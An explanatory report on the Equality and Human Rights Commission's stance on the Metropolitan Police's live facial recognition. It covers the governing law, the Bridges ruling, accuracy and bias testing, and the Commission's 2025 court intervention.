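# The Equality and Human Rights Commission on live facial recognition by the Metropolitan Police

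## Live facial recognition, the Commission and the law that applies

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (the Commission) is the public body that enforces equality law and promotes human rights in Great Britain. In March 2020 it called for police in England and Wales to suspend their use of live facial recognition (LFR), which uses cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a police list in real time. In 2025 it joined a court case to argue that the LFR policy of the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main force, breached human rights law. The High Court upheld the policy in April 2026.

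The Met has used LFR since 2016 and, after a trial phase, put it into full operation in January 2020. According to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), ten forces in England and Wales have used it, and the Met recorded 962 arrests as a direct result of LFR between September 2024 and September 2025.

### How a deployment works

Before a deployment, officers assemble a watchlist of images the police already hold of people they are looking for, such as suspects and missing people. The software turns each face on the list into a set of numbers, which the Met calls a biometric template. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on the Met's policy, describes what happens next, and neither side disputed that account.

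A person who walks past a police camera enters the "Zone of Recognition", the area in which the camera can produce a reliable image of a face. This area is generally smaller than the camera's whole field of view. The software finds the person's face, makes a biometric template from it and compares that template with the ones on the watchlist, which produces a similarity score. What happens next depends on whether the score exceeds the similarity threshold, a number the police have set in advance.

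If it does not, the system deletes her template immediately and automatically. An officer watches the footage live to check that the equipment is working, but the software blurs her face on that officer's screen. The Met deletes the footage within 31 days, with some exceptions, and the watchlist within 24 hours.

If her score exceeds the threshold, the software produces an alert, which means only that the two faces resemble each other to a certain degree. Specially trained officers then compare the images and decide whether the match is "viable" and what to do, which may mean stopping her and asking her to prove who she is. If she is not the person on the watchlist, the alert was false. Choosing the threshold is both a policing and a technical decision, because raising it cuts the number of false alerts but makes the system miss more of the people police are looking for.

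Police also use this kind of software to search the Police National Database. The Home Office reports that they run more than 25,000 of these searches a month, usually to identify someone from CCTV or phone images after a crime. Those searches look for a person police already want to identify, whereas LFR scans everyone who walks past the camera, and police have no interest in the overwhelming majority of them.

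### Where the police get the power

Parliament has passed no Act specifically on LFR, so police rely on the common law, which judges have developed case by case. Officers have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and the courts have long accepted that this duty gives them the power to collect, keep and use information, including photographs of people. This power does not cover what the Supreme Court has called "intrusive methods", such as entering private property, and police need statutory authority to take fingerprints or DNA swabs.

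The High Court held in 2019 that LFR is not physically intrusive, so the common law is enough to authorise its use. This was the first round of Edward Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police, which ended with the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020). The High Court found the authority for watchlists partly in statute, for people whom police have arrested, and partly in the common law, for others of possible interest. Nobody contested this reasoning on appeal, and the claimants in the 2026 case accepted it too. The litigation has really been about how strictly the rules must limit police use of LFR, rather than whether police may use it at all.

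Those rules come from the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010, official guidance and each force's own policy. The Home Office calls this a "patchwork". It says a resident of Croydon, in south London, who wanted to understand the basis for LFR on the local high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation and a national guidance document, as well as the force's policy, legal documents and impact assessments. Ministers maintain that the patchwork is a lawful basis for what police do now, but concede that it is too complicated to support use on a much larger scale. In December 2025 they opened a consultation on a specific framework. By contrast, Parliament wrote detailed rules for DNA and fingerprints in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

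### Convention rights and the two questions

The Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) in UK law and requires police forces to comply with it. Four of the Convention's articles are relevant to live facial recognition. Article 8 protects private and family life. Article 10 protects the freedom to hold opinions and exchange information, and Article 11 protects the freedom to assemble peacefully and associate with others. Both become relevant when police put cameras near a protest. Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights, so a claimant who relies on it must first show that the facts fall within the scope of another article.

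The High Court held in *Bridges* that LFR interferes with Article 8 because the software extracts unique biometric data from a person's face and compares it with a list. The interference occurs even when the system discards the data almost at once. An ordinary police photograph of someone in a public street does not interfere with Article 8.

An interference with the rights in Articles 8, 10 and 11 is not a breach if it meets two conditions. It must be "in accordance with the law" (the wording in Articles 10 and 11 is "prescribed by law", which both sides in the 2026 case treated as raising the same issue). It must also be "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the listed aims, such as preventing crime. Lawyers call the first condition "quality of law" and the second "proportionality". People outside the courts often confuse the two, which makes the Commission's case hard to follow.

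Quality of law requires rules that people can find and understand, and that let them foresee in a general way how officials may use the power. People need not be able to predict when police will use it on them. The rules must also protect people against arbitrary decisions, which Lord Bingham, then the senior law lord, described as decisions made on "personal whim, caprice, malice, predilection". In the formula Holgate and Farbey applied, a power fails if its scope is "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it". A published police policy can supply the necessary rules if it sits within a legal framework and someone can enforce it. The power can leave officials wide discretion if settled principles govern how they use it. The courts ask for more precision when a power is more intrusive, and in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal placed the intrusiveness of LFR somewhere between that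 of keeping photographs and intelligence notes on file and that of keeping fingerprints and DNA.

Two cases on stop and search show how much discretion the law allows the police. In *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach in a counter-terrorism power that let officers search people without any grounds for suspicion. The guidance told officers how to carry out a search but did not restrict the decision to make one. Five years later, in *Roberts*, the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons. The authorisation had to rest on a reasonable belief supported by evidence and covered a defined area for a limited time. The police had to keep a written record of the grounds, and the searching officer had to explain the search to the person. Both powers let officers search people who had done nothing wrong, but under the second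 a court could check afterwards whether officers had followed the rules.

To decide whether an interference with a right is proportionate, UK courts generally ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting the right, whether the measure serves that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved it, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. These are questions of degree, and answering them requires evidence about benefits and harms that is largely unnecessary for the first inquiry.

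Suppose a force published a rule requiring officers to scan everyone who enters any London railway station, every day, to find people with unpaid parking fines. The rule would very likely pass the quality of law test, because anyone could read it and see what it means for them, and it leaves officers no discretion to use arbitrarily. But it would almost certainly be disproportionate, since it would subject millions of people to biometric checks over trivial debts.

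A court first considers whether the rules have the quality of law. If they do not, it finds a breach without assessing proportionality. If they do, the policy as a whole or any particular deployment may still be disproportionate.

### The public sector equality duty

Equality law binds the police separately from the Convention, in two ways. The more familiar is the ban on discrimination in the Equality Act 2010. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule or practice to everyone when it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the body applying it cannot justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Both concern how an authority has treated people, or would treat them.

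The public sector equality duty concerns how a public authority makes decisions. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires an authority, whenever it exercises its functions, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and other conduct that the Act prohibits, to advance equality of opportunity, and to foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not. The duty covers eight protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity. Advancing equality of opportunity includes considering how to remove or reduce the disadvantages that people suffer because of one of these characteristics.

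"Due regard" is a vague phrase, so judges have had to define it. The principles the Court of Appeal restated in *Bridges* are fairly demanding. An authority must exercise the duty in substance, with rigour and an open mind, and cannot satisfy it by ticking boxes. It cannot delegate the duty, which continues after the first decision. It must obtain any information it needs but lacks. Once it has met these requirements, the authority decides how much weight to give equality against other considerations. In *PSED*, the barrister James Goudie (2020) summarised the court's answer to the complaint that a duty about process is weak: good processes tend to produce better decisions, and they make public bodies accountable whatever the outcome.

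A force can breach the duty without discriminating against anyone. If it bought LFR software without asking whether the software made more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones, it would very probably be in breach, even if later tests found no difference. A force can also comply with the duty by studying the question carefully before going ahead, and still discriminate indirectly if the system in practice puts one group at a disadvantage that the force cannot justify.

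Older discrimination law imposed liability only on those who could be shown to have discriminated. After the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, the public inquiry into the Met's failed investigation of the murder of a Black teenager, Parliament added a duty on race so that authorities would have to examine their own practices before anyone proved a wrong. That duty was the forerunner of section 149. The section 149 duty is broad, but under section 156 someone who believes the police ignored it cannot bring a private-law claim for damages on that ground. They must seek judicial review, in which a court examines the lawfulness of a public body's decision, or the Commission can act instead.

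### What the Commission can do

The Commission opened in October 2007, replacing three separate bodies for sex, race and disability, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. It cannot ban a police technology or give a binding ruling that one is unlawful. Its powers come from the Equality Act 2006, which words its duties unevenly. The Commission must "enforce" the Equality Act 2010, but it must "encourage" public authorities to comply with the Convention.

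Much of the Commission's work is persuasion, which does not bind police forces. It can advise the government on how well equality and human rights law is working, recommend changes to that law, do research, publish its views and hold inquiries. The Equality Act 2006 does not expressly empower it to report to United Nations bodies. The nearest provisions are the general power to publish information and advice, and a power to co-operate with people interested in human rights in the UK "or elsewhere". However, the United Nations has accredited the Commission as an "A status" national human rights institution, and reporting on the UK's record is an ordinary part of that role.

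The Commission has more power to enforce the equality duty. Under sections 31 and 32 of the Equality Act 2006, it can assess whether an authority has complied with the duty. If it thinks the authority has not, it can serve a compliance notice, but only after an assessment and only on matters connected with the results. The authority must then comply and, within 28 days, report in writing on the steps it has taken or proposes to take. If it does not, the Commission can enforce the notice only by asking the High Court for an order.

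The Commission has a separate procedure for discrimination. If it suspects an unlawful act, it can investigate, and if satisfied that one occurred, it can issue an "unlawful act notice", which may require an action plan. The recipient has six weeks to appeal. The Commission can also ask a county court for an injunction to prevent an unlawful act that it thinks is likely. These powers are the closest it comes to declaring police conduct unlawful, but they do not cover human rights complaints, because section 34 of the Equality Act 2006 limits "unlawful" here to breaches of the Equality Act 2010. That excludes breaches of the Convention and breaches of the equality duty alone.

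To enforce Convention rights, therefore, the Commission has to go to court. Section 30 allows it to start a judicial review or to intervene in someone else's. Ordinarily only a victim can bring a claim under the Human Rights Act. The Commission can bring one without being a victim, provided the act in question has at least one actual or potential victim, but it cannot recover damages. An intervener makes submissions in a case to which it is not a party, with the court's permission and within limits the court sets. The parties decide which grounds to argue, and the judges can reject the intervener's submissions.

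## The 2020 call for suspension and the equality duty after it

### The Met's trials

Between 2016 and 2019 the Met ran ten trials of live facial recognition during real policing operations. Two researchers from the University of Essex, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, observed the last six, starting at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford in June 2018. They joined officers in the control rooms, talked to the teams making stops in the street, attended briefings and read the Met's legal documents. Their funding came from outside the police, and the Met chose not to respond to a draft of their report.

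Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, analysed 42 alerts. Officers in the control room rejected 16 because they did not believe the two images showed the same person. Police tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software had been right about eight and wrong about 14, even though an officer had looked at every match first. Fewer than one in five of the 42 alerts were verifiably correct.

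The researchers also criticised how the Met had set up the trials. It had concentrated on technical accuracy and had no clear plan for finding out whether LFR was useful to the police. It was also doing research while making arrests, which confused the question of consent. Under research ethics, someone who avoids the cameras is declining to take part, but a police officer may find the same behaviour suspicious. Police in Berlin had avoided this problem by using a watchlist of volunteers.

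People listed as "wanted" on the watchlists could be wanted by a court or merely by police for questioning, over a range of offences. Some records were out of date, so the software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser matters that would probably not have put them on the list.

Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. They found that no law expressly authorised LFR, and that the Met had published no clear guidance online about when it would use the technology and had not properly considered less intrusive alternatives. They took no position on police use of LFR in general.

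The Met announced on 24 January 2020 that it would start using LFR operationally. Computer Weekly's *Equality watchdog calls on police to stop using facial recognition* lists the warnings the force had received by then. In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had said that police should not go beyond the existing pilots until they had resolved concerns about effectiveness and bias. In October 2019 the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had asked for a binding code of practice.

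### The Commission's submission to the United Nations

On 12 March 2020, seven weeks after the Met's announcement, the Commission made its own call for suspension in evidence to the United Nations. The evidence concerned the UK's compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UK agreed to follow in 1976. Parliament has never written the Covenant into UK law as it has the Convention, so the submission could put pressure on the government but could not lead to a court order. The 95-page report covered many topics besides LFR, including immigration detention and the Grenfell Tower fire, according to *‘Suspend’ Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (Walawalkar, 2020).

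In a press release, *Facial recognition technology and predictive policing algorithms out-pacing the law*, the Commission called on police in England and Wales to suspend both automated facial recognition and predictive algorithms, which analyse data to forecast crime, until their impact had been independently scrutinised and the law had been improved. It wanted any later decision to use them to be based on independent impact assessments. The police could have arranged the scrutiny themselves, but only ministers and Parliament could improve the legal framework. The Commission was not asking for a permanent ban, and its chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, welcomed the "new, more effective ways of policing crimes" that technology offered.

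The Commission's main legal objection was that facial recognition rested "solely on common law powers" and might therefore breach the Covenant's right to privacy. This was hard to argue in March 2020, because the High Court had held six months earlier that the common law was enough. The campaign group Big Brother Watch read the submission as going further. In *UK’s civil and political rights record under review*, a piece for the group first published on the Commission's website, Ferris (2020) welcomed the submission's analysis that the surveillance was "inherently disproportionate".

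The Commission relied on freedom of information requests by Big Brother Watch, which showed that the Met's facial recognition had been "96% inaccurate" since 2016. This figure is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of passers-by the software misidentified. The Commission also wrote that many algorithms "disproportionately misidentify Black people and women" and so could discriminate. This claim was about facial recognition software in general, and the Commission gave no test results for the Met's own system.

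The Commission's remaining concern was that people who feel watched censor themselves, which would restrict freedom of expression and association. In the press release and the passages that Computer Weekly quoted, the Commission raised this concern about predictive policing and the large amounts of personal data it uses, although Walawalkar reported it as an argument about LFR. Campaigners such as Kevin Blowe of the Network for Police Monitoring argued more directly that LFR deters protesters. Blowe told Computer Weekly that people who expected constant scanning would be much less likely to attend a demonstration.

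The Commission also reported that 14 police forces were using or planning to use predictive technology. The campaign group Liberty had given the same number in its 2019 report *Policing by Machine*, as Statewatch's *UK* notes.

The Met's commissioner, Cressida Dick, had defended LFR in a speech a few weeks before the submission. She said it had a "very strong" legal basis, but she also wanted legislation on new police technology. She argued that protecting the public from "a knife through the chest" mattered much more than law-abiding people's concern about an image that police would not store. Liberty called her comments "dangerous and misleading". The Home Office had already approved facial recognition, according to UKAuthority's *Human rights group protests police use of facial recognition*.

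Police did not suspend LFR. The Met deployed it nine times from 2020 to 2022 and 96 times between 2023 and May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Automated police tech contributes to UK structural racism problem*. The earlier period included the Covid lockdowns, so the low number of deployments is poor evidence that the Commission had any effect.

### What the Court of Appeal decided in *Bridges*

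The courts had more influence than the Commission. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case in which the Commission did not intervene. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, called it the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said South Wales Police had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, once in a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and once outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He said that the first time, he saw no sign or other warning until he was close to the police van. The force was then running a long trial, and it may have scanned around 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018.

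The court found that the force's rules failed the quality of law test because they left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges called these the "who" and "where" questions.

The force's privacy assessment allowed watchlists to include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court accepted that the first three categories were objective, but the last could cover anyone who interested the police. The force's only statement on location was that it had used LFR at all types of event, from music and sport to indoor arenas. This did not limit where officers could use it in future. The force could, for example, have required reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the location.

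A published local policy could close both gaps, and the court did not say that Parliament had to legislate. The judges declined to write the policy themselves. They suggested that clear rules on who could be on the watchlist might largely settle where the cameras could be used, because police would usually go where they expected to find the people on the list. They also wanted the rules to require the almost instant deletion of unmatched faces, which the force's documents described only as something the system did.

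Bridges lost on proportionality, which the court did not need to decide but addressed because it had heard full argument. His lawyers said that the High Court should have weighed the effect on everybody the cameras scanned, instead of the effect on him alone. The judges replied that his case was about two deployments and their effect on him. They added that the effect on each of the other passers-by was just as negligible, and that a negligible effect does not gain weight because many people experience it. They accepted that a court might need to consider everyone affected when the challenge is to a general policy. The judgment therefore left room for a proportionality challenge to LFR on a larger scale.

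### The finding on the equality duty

Bridges also argued that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by never finding out whether its software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. He did not allege that it did. The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in this argument because nobody had produced firm evidence of bias in the software the force used.

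His expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had explained that a system's accuracy can depend on the images its developers used to train it. If the force did not know what those images were, it would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased. The High Court answered that the force would find it equally hard to confirm that the software was unbiased, and treated this as a weakness in the claim.

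The Court of Appeal saw the lack of evidence of bias as the reason the force had to investigate. The judges said that demanding such evidence before requiring an authority to look for it put the cart before the horse. The force had carried out only an initial equality assessment, in April 2017. The Commission's evidence to the United Nations had also lacked results for the particular software that police were using, but under this ruling that gap is a reason for the police to obtain them.

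South Wales Police argued that a human check protected the public, because nobody would be stopped unless an officer agreed with the software. The court answered that the equality duty is about process, so a later check could not replace an enquiry at the start. It added that people are bad at identifying strangers, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. In the Met's trials, for example, officers stopped 22 people after checking the match, and 14 of them turned out to be someone else.

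This reasoning creates a difficulty for a force that buys its software. In *Bridges*, the vendor would not disclose the details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought this understandable but held that it did not enable the force to discharge its own duty, which cannot be delegated. A force therefore cannot rely on a vendor's assurance alone that its product is fair.

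The equality duty does not require the impossible, and a police force can test software without seeing inside it. The force can run the system on people whose identity, sex and ethnicity it knows and count the mistakes for each group, or pay someone independent to do so. It makes sense to arrange the testing before signing the contract, when the force can still choose another supplier.

A force would find it hard to get the same answer from its ordinary deployments. It knows who triggered a false alert, but the system immediately deletes everyone else's templates and keeps no record of their ethnicity. If half of the false alerts involved Black people, that would suggest a serious problem if the crowd was one-tenth Black, but not if it was half Black. Deleting the templates protects people's privacy, but it also makes a separate test for bias more necessary.

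### The 2022 guidance

In September 2022 the Commission published guidance on how the equality duty applies when public bodies use AI, with examples of how these systems can lead to discrimination. It announced at the same time that it would work with about 30 local authorities from October, amid concerns that automated systems were wrongly flagging some families as a fraud risk. *A change is hopefully gonna come*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that the Commission expected to report initial findings in early 2023.

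The Commission's plans for facial recognition were much vaguer. It said it was "exploring how best to use its powers" to examine the technology, following concerns about the effect on ethnic minorities. It already had the power to assess whether a police force was complying with the equality duty. Guidance only explains what the law requires, so a force that wanted to comply still needed reliable figures for its own system.

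### The National Physical Laboratory test

Those figures came out in spring 2023. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, had tested NEC's NeoFace V4, the software that both the Met and South Wales Police used. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported on LFR and on two other uses of the software: searching stored images after a crime, and identifying someone from a photograph an officer takes on the spot. For the live test, volunteers walked past police cameras among members of the public. The laboratory knew who the volunteers were, so it could compare the system's mistakes across ethnic groups, ages and sexes.

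At a similarity threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000 images, the false positive rate was 0.017%, or about one false alert for every 6,000 people who walked past. With 1,000 images, it was 0.002%, or about one in 50,000. A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because the software compares each face with more people, any of whom might look similar.

The "96% inaccurate" figure that the Commission cited in 2020 measures something different from these numbers. If 6,000 people walked past a camera linked to a watchlist of 10,000, and the software correctly spotted the one wanted person among them, it would also produce about one false alert at the laboratory's rate. Half of its alerts would be wrong, although it had made a mistake about only about one passer-by in 6,000. Accuracy had also improved. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding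 and oversight still required over police use* (2023) described the improvement as substantial while still calling for more oversight. The figures from the Met's trials show how LFR performed before 2020, and the laboratory's figures are for one version of one product in 2023.

At a threshold of 0.6, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in performance by race or sex. At lower thresholds, false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people. The police and their critics emphasised different parts of this result. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* highlights that the differences are not significant at some settings. Big Brother Watch (2023) said that the test confirmed "significant race and sex biases" which police could choose settings to mitigate. Both accounts are fair. Whoever sets the threshold therefore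 also decides how unequal the errors may be, so the equality duty applies to that choice as much as to the purchase of the technology.

"No statistically significant difference" is also a weaker finding than "no difference", especially when mistakes are this rare. If the false alert rate were really 0.017% for white people and twice that for Black people, scanning 10,000 people from each group would produce about two false alerts for white people and three or four for Black people. That gap would be too small to distinguish from chance. Ruling out a modest disparity takes far more people than ruling out a large one.

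A test like this supplies the information that South Wales Police had failed to obtain, but it cannot show that a force gave that information proper thought, as the equality duty requires. A chief constable who commissioned an excellent study but did not read it would still be in breach. The duty also applies before and at the time of a decision, and results from 2023 could not show what the Met had considered when it began operational use in January 2020.

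The test also leaves out much of what happens in a deployment. Police choose whose pictures go on the watchlist and which neighbourhoods get the cameras, and both choices affect who is scanned and stopped, even if the software treats every face equally. After the results came out, Dadge argued in *Facial recognition policing* that accuracy was only one issue among many, and pointed to operational procedures and the role of private technology companies. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) describes a workshop on the test where participants discussed a method for assessing intrusions on privacy that covers human inspection and data management as well as algorithms.

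Police also have to repeat the exercise when they change software. In 2023 the laboratory found no demographic variation when it used NEC's product to search stored images. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reports that a later test found bias in a different company's product, which police use to search the national database. The National Police Chiefs' Council updated its equality assessments, and the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In March 2026 the laboratory reported on another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4. It used the same method and dataset as in 2023, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, so a force can compare the products before it buys one.

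## The 2025 intervention and its grounds

### Shaun Thompson's stop and the claim

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, after he walked past their cameras near London Bridge station and set off an alert. Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols the streets to keep young people away from violence. The software had matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

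Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but questioned him anyway and made him prove who he was. When he would not give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone, and they ended the stop after checking police computer records on his brother. They had kept him for 30 minutes, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. South Wales Police had argued in *Bridges* that an officer's check protects the public from the software's mistakes, but Thompson had to answer questions even though the officers suspected a mistake.

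Thompson went to court in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop. Carlo's own complaint was about protest, as she had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced it would use LFR there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for fear of the cameras. Big Brother Watch supported the claimants' case and agreed to cover any of the Met's costs that they had to pay, according to 11KBW's *High Court hands down costs capping judgment* (2025), a note from the chambers of the Met's barristers.

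The original claim was that the Met's rules did too little to limit who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go, the same two faults the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales. The Met had already decided in March 2024 to review those rules. In June it asked to pause the case, accepting that parts of the policy were unclear and might look more permissive than it intended. A judge allowed the pause, and the Met published a new policy on 11 September 2024 (the 2024 policy).

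In November the claimants amended their case to challenge the new policy. The two sides settled the original claim in December, and the Met agreed to pay Thompson. His stop had happened under the old policy, so the court would not decide whether officers had treated him lawfully. His experience could still illustrate what a false alert can lead to.

### What the 2024 policy allows

The 2024 policy allows LFR in hotspots, in operations to protect an event or critical national infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that someone eligible for a watchlist is likely to be at a particular place. Crime hotspots account for nearly all the deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

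A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Officers can judge this from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". In practice the Met lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on how many crimes occurred there over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they occurred on. It then adjusts each score to account for neighbouring hexagons, so that a cluster of crime on a boundary still shows up.

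This definition is much more precise about a hotspot's size than about how bad crime has to be. The top quarter is measured within each local command, so even the safest part of London has hotspots. A place can also qualify because crime is rising there, whatever the level. Officers may put the cameras in the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of it.

The watchlist for a crime hotspot is partly local. An authorising officer must identify the main types of offence in the area, which are broad categories such as theft, drugs and violence, and the local command can then list people it reasonably suspects of those offences. The list may also include three other groups, even if they have no connection with the area: people suspected of serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and offenders whom several agencies jointly supervise to protect the public.

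The Met can use LFR at an event only if it expects the public to attend and has intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. It used this power at Notting Hill in August 2025 and the infrastructure power at Heathrow Airport that November. Event watchlists can include people with terrorism convictions and people under court orders connected with violence or sexual offences. When police act on specific intelligence, they may also look for missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime.

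The Metropolitan Police's policy does not include the catch-all category that the Court of Appeal had criticised in *Bridges*. This made the claimants' complaint about who could be on a watchlist much weaker, and they concentrated on where the cameras could go. An authorising officer must also find each deployment proportionate and refuse permission if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim.

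### The intervention

On 2 July 2025, the High Court gave the Commission permission to intervene. The Commission could make limited written submissions and rely on a witness statement by Angharad Davies, who had led its work on police use of facial recognition since October 2023. Its barristers, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, did not argue the case orally.

The Commission announced the intervention on 20 August, days before the Notting Hill Carnival. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, had just defended using LFR at the carnival, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met's use of facial recognition is unlawful, regulator says* (2025), which welcomed the Commission's support. The Commission said the Met's policy was incompatible with the Convention rights to privacy, free expression and free assembly. It also acknowledged the technology's "potential value" to policing, as Local Government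 Lawyer's *Met Police use of facial recognition technology must comply with human rights* reported. Davies similarly told the court in writing that responsible use "can play a role in preventing and tackling crime".

The Commission's position in 2025 was narrower than in 2020, when it objected that LFR rested solely on common law powers. It now supported an argument that the Metropolitan Police's policy left officers too much discretion.

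### The Commission's arguments

Masters and Jackson asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive LFR is, because the technology had developed since *Bridges*. If the judges had placed LFR closer to fingerprints and DNA than the Court of Appeal did, they would have required more precise rules. A phrase such as "operational experience" might then have been too vague, even if it was clear enough for a less intrusive power. The Commission could therefore have helped the claimants win without finding a new fault in the policy's wording.

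One reason the Commission gave was that LFR enables "mass surveillance" by processing the sensitive data of many thousands of people. The Court of Appeal had already taken this into account in 2020, noting that the data was sensitive, the processing was automatic and police had no interest in the vast majority of those scanned, so the Commission needed to show that something had changed.

The scale of deployment had certainly grown. South Wales Police had scanned an average of around 10,000 faces at each of its 50 or so deployments in 2017 and 2018. The Commission's figures for the Met come to about 13,000 faces per deployment, over 130 deployments in eight months. The main difference was frequency, which matters because the same people may walk past the cameras repeatedly. The Met's 2026 record lists 25 deployments between January and August in North End, a shopping street in Croydon. Someone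 who works there could have had her face scanned dozens of times without being of interest to the police, whereas Edward Bridges complained of two occasions.

The Commission also argued that mistakes have serious consequences, citing Thompson's case. The 2024 policy partly addresses this concern. Under it, officers should not treat an alert alone as enough to arrest, search or detain someone, and they must consider what might have caused it. However, they are still generally expected to approach the person. An innocent passer-by who triggers an alert can therefore expect a conversation with the police, and Thompson's case shows how such a conversation can escalate.

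In the last argument, Davies wrote that using LFR at demonstrations could deter people from attending, and that police should need "a higher justification" to use it there. The submissions also warned more broadly that states may use digital technology to suppress dissent. Carlo's decision to miss the Coronation demonstration is an example of the deterrent effect, though she is a professional campaigner against LFR and most protesters may care less. The 2024 policy does not exclude protests, but it requires the authorising officer to consider whether LFR would discourage people from taking part and to weigh that with everything else. The Commission wanted police to need a stronger justification for using LFR at protests than elsewhere.

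That demand fits more naturally under proportionality than quality of law, as does much of what the Commission said in public. Its chief executive, John Kirkpatrick, accepted that LFR could help combat serious crime, but the Commission stressed that deployments must be necessary and proportionate, according to Computer Weekly's *UK equality watchdog*. The claimants had not raised proportionality, and an intervener cannot add a ground of its own. The Commission's best points about protest could therefore help only if they persuaded the judges that the rules needed to be tighter, which they did not.

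### The Met's reply

A Met spokesperson told The Independent that its use of LFR was "both lawful and proportionate". According to the BBC's *Human rights regulator criticises Met's use of facial recognition cameras*, the force said it had made more than 1,000 arrests with LFR since January 2024. The force was also confident that its use of LFR "is lawful and follows the policy". PublicTechnology's *Equalities regulator finds police use of facial recognition falls short* (2025) repeated that comment and cited a letter in which Rowley called LFR important to keeping the Carnival safe.

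The Met cannot answer a complaint that its policy is too loose by showing that it follows the policy, or by citing the number of arrests. Arrests would, however, be important evidence if a court were deciding whether LFR was proportionate. The Met later had more of this evidence from the two days of the Carnival, when it arrested 61 people and stopped 30 registered sex offenders, three of whom were breaching their conditions, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

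### The Commission's statistics

A statistician at the Commission analysed the Met's records for 11 September 2024 to 10 May 2025. Over 130 deployments, the system extracted and checked the biometric data of 1,707,194 people. This is probably a count of faces rather than of different people, since the system deletes unmatched templates and could not recognise someone who came back. The watchlists ranged from 13,419 to 19,199 images and averaged 15,537. Police identified an average of 0.06% of the people on the list at each deployment, with a range of zero to 0.16%.

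Dividing 1,707,194 faces by 130 deployments gives about 13,000 faces per deployment, and 0.06% of 15,537 gives roughly nine identifications. Both figures are approximate, especially the second, because it multiplies two averages and the percentage is rounded. A typical deployment therefore scanned around 1,400 people for each person it identified.

The Met's records suggest this estimate is about right. On 6 January 2026, for example, police used a watchlist of 16,843 images on Ilford High Street. The cameras scanned an estimated 18,285 faces and produced 12 correct alerts, which led to seven arrests.

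The 0.06% figure does not measure the software's accuracy, because nearly everyone on a list of 15,000 people will be away from the cameras on any given afternoon. It is still a fair reason to ask why the lists need to be so long, since longer lists produce more false alerts. The value of the nine identifications also depends on how much police time they took and how many of those people officers would have found anyway. The Commission's figures do not settle either point.

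### Who triggers the alerts

In August 2025 the Commission also said that Black men triggered more alerts than expected from their share of London's population. Holgate and Farbey do not mention this in their summary of the Commission's evidence. The claimants raised no issue under the public sector equality duty, and equality law was barely argued in the case, although the Commission has special responsibility for it.

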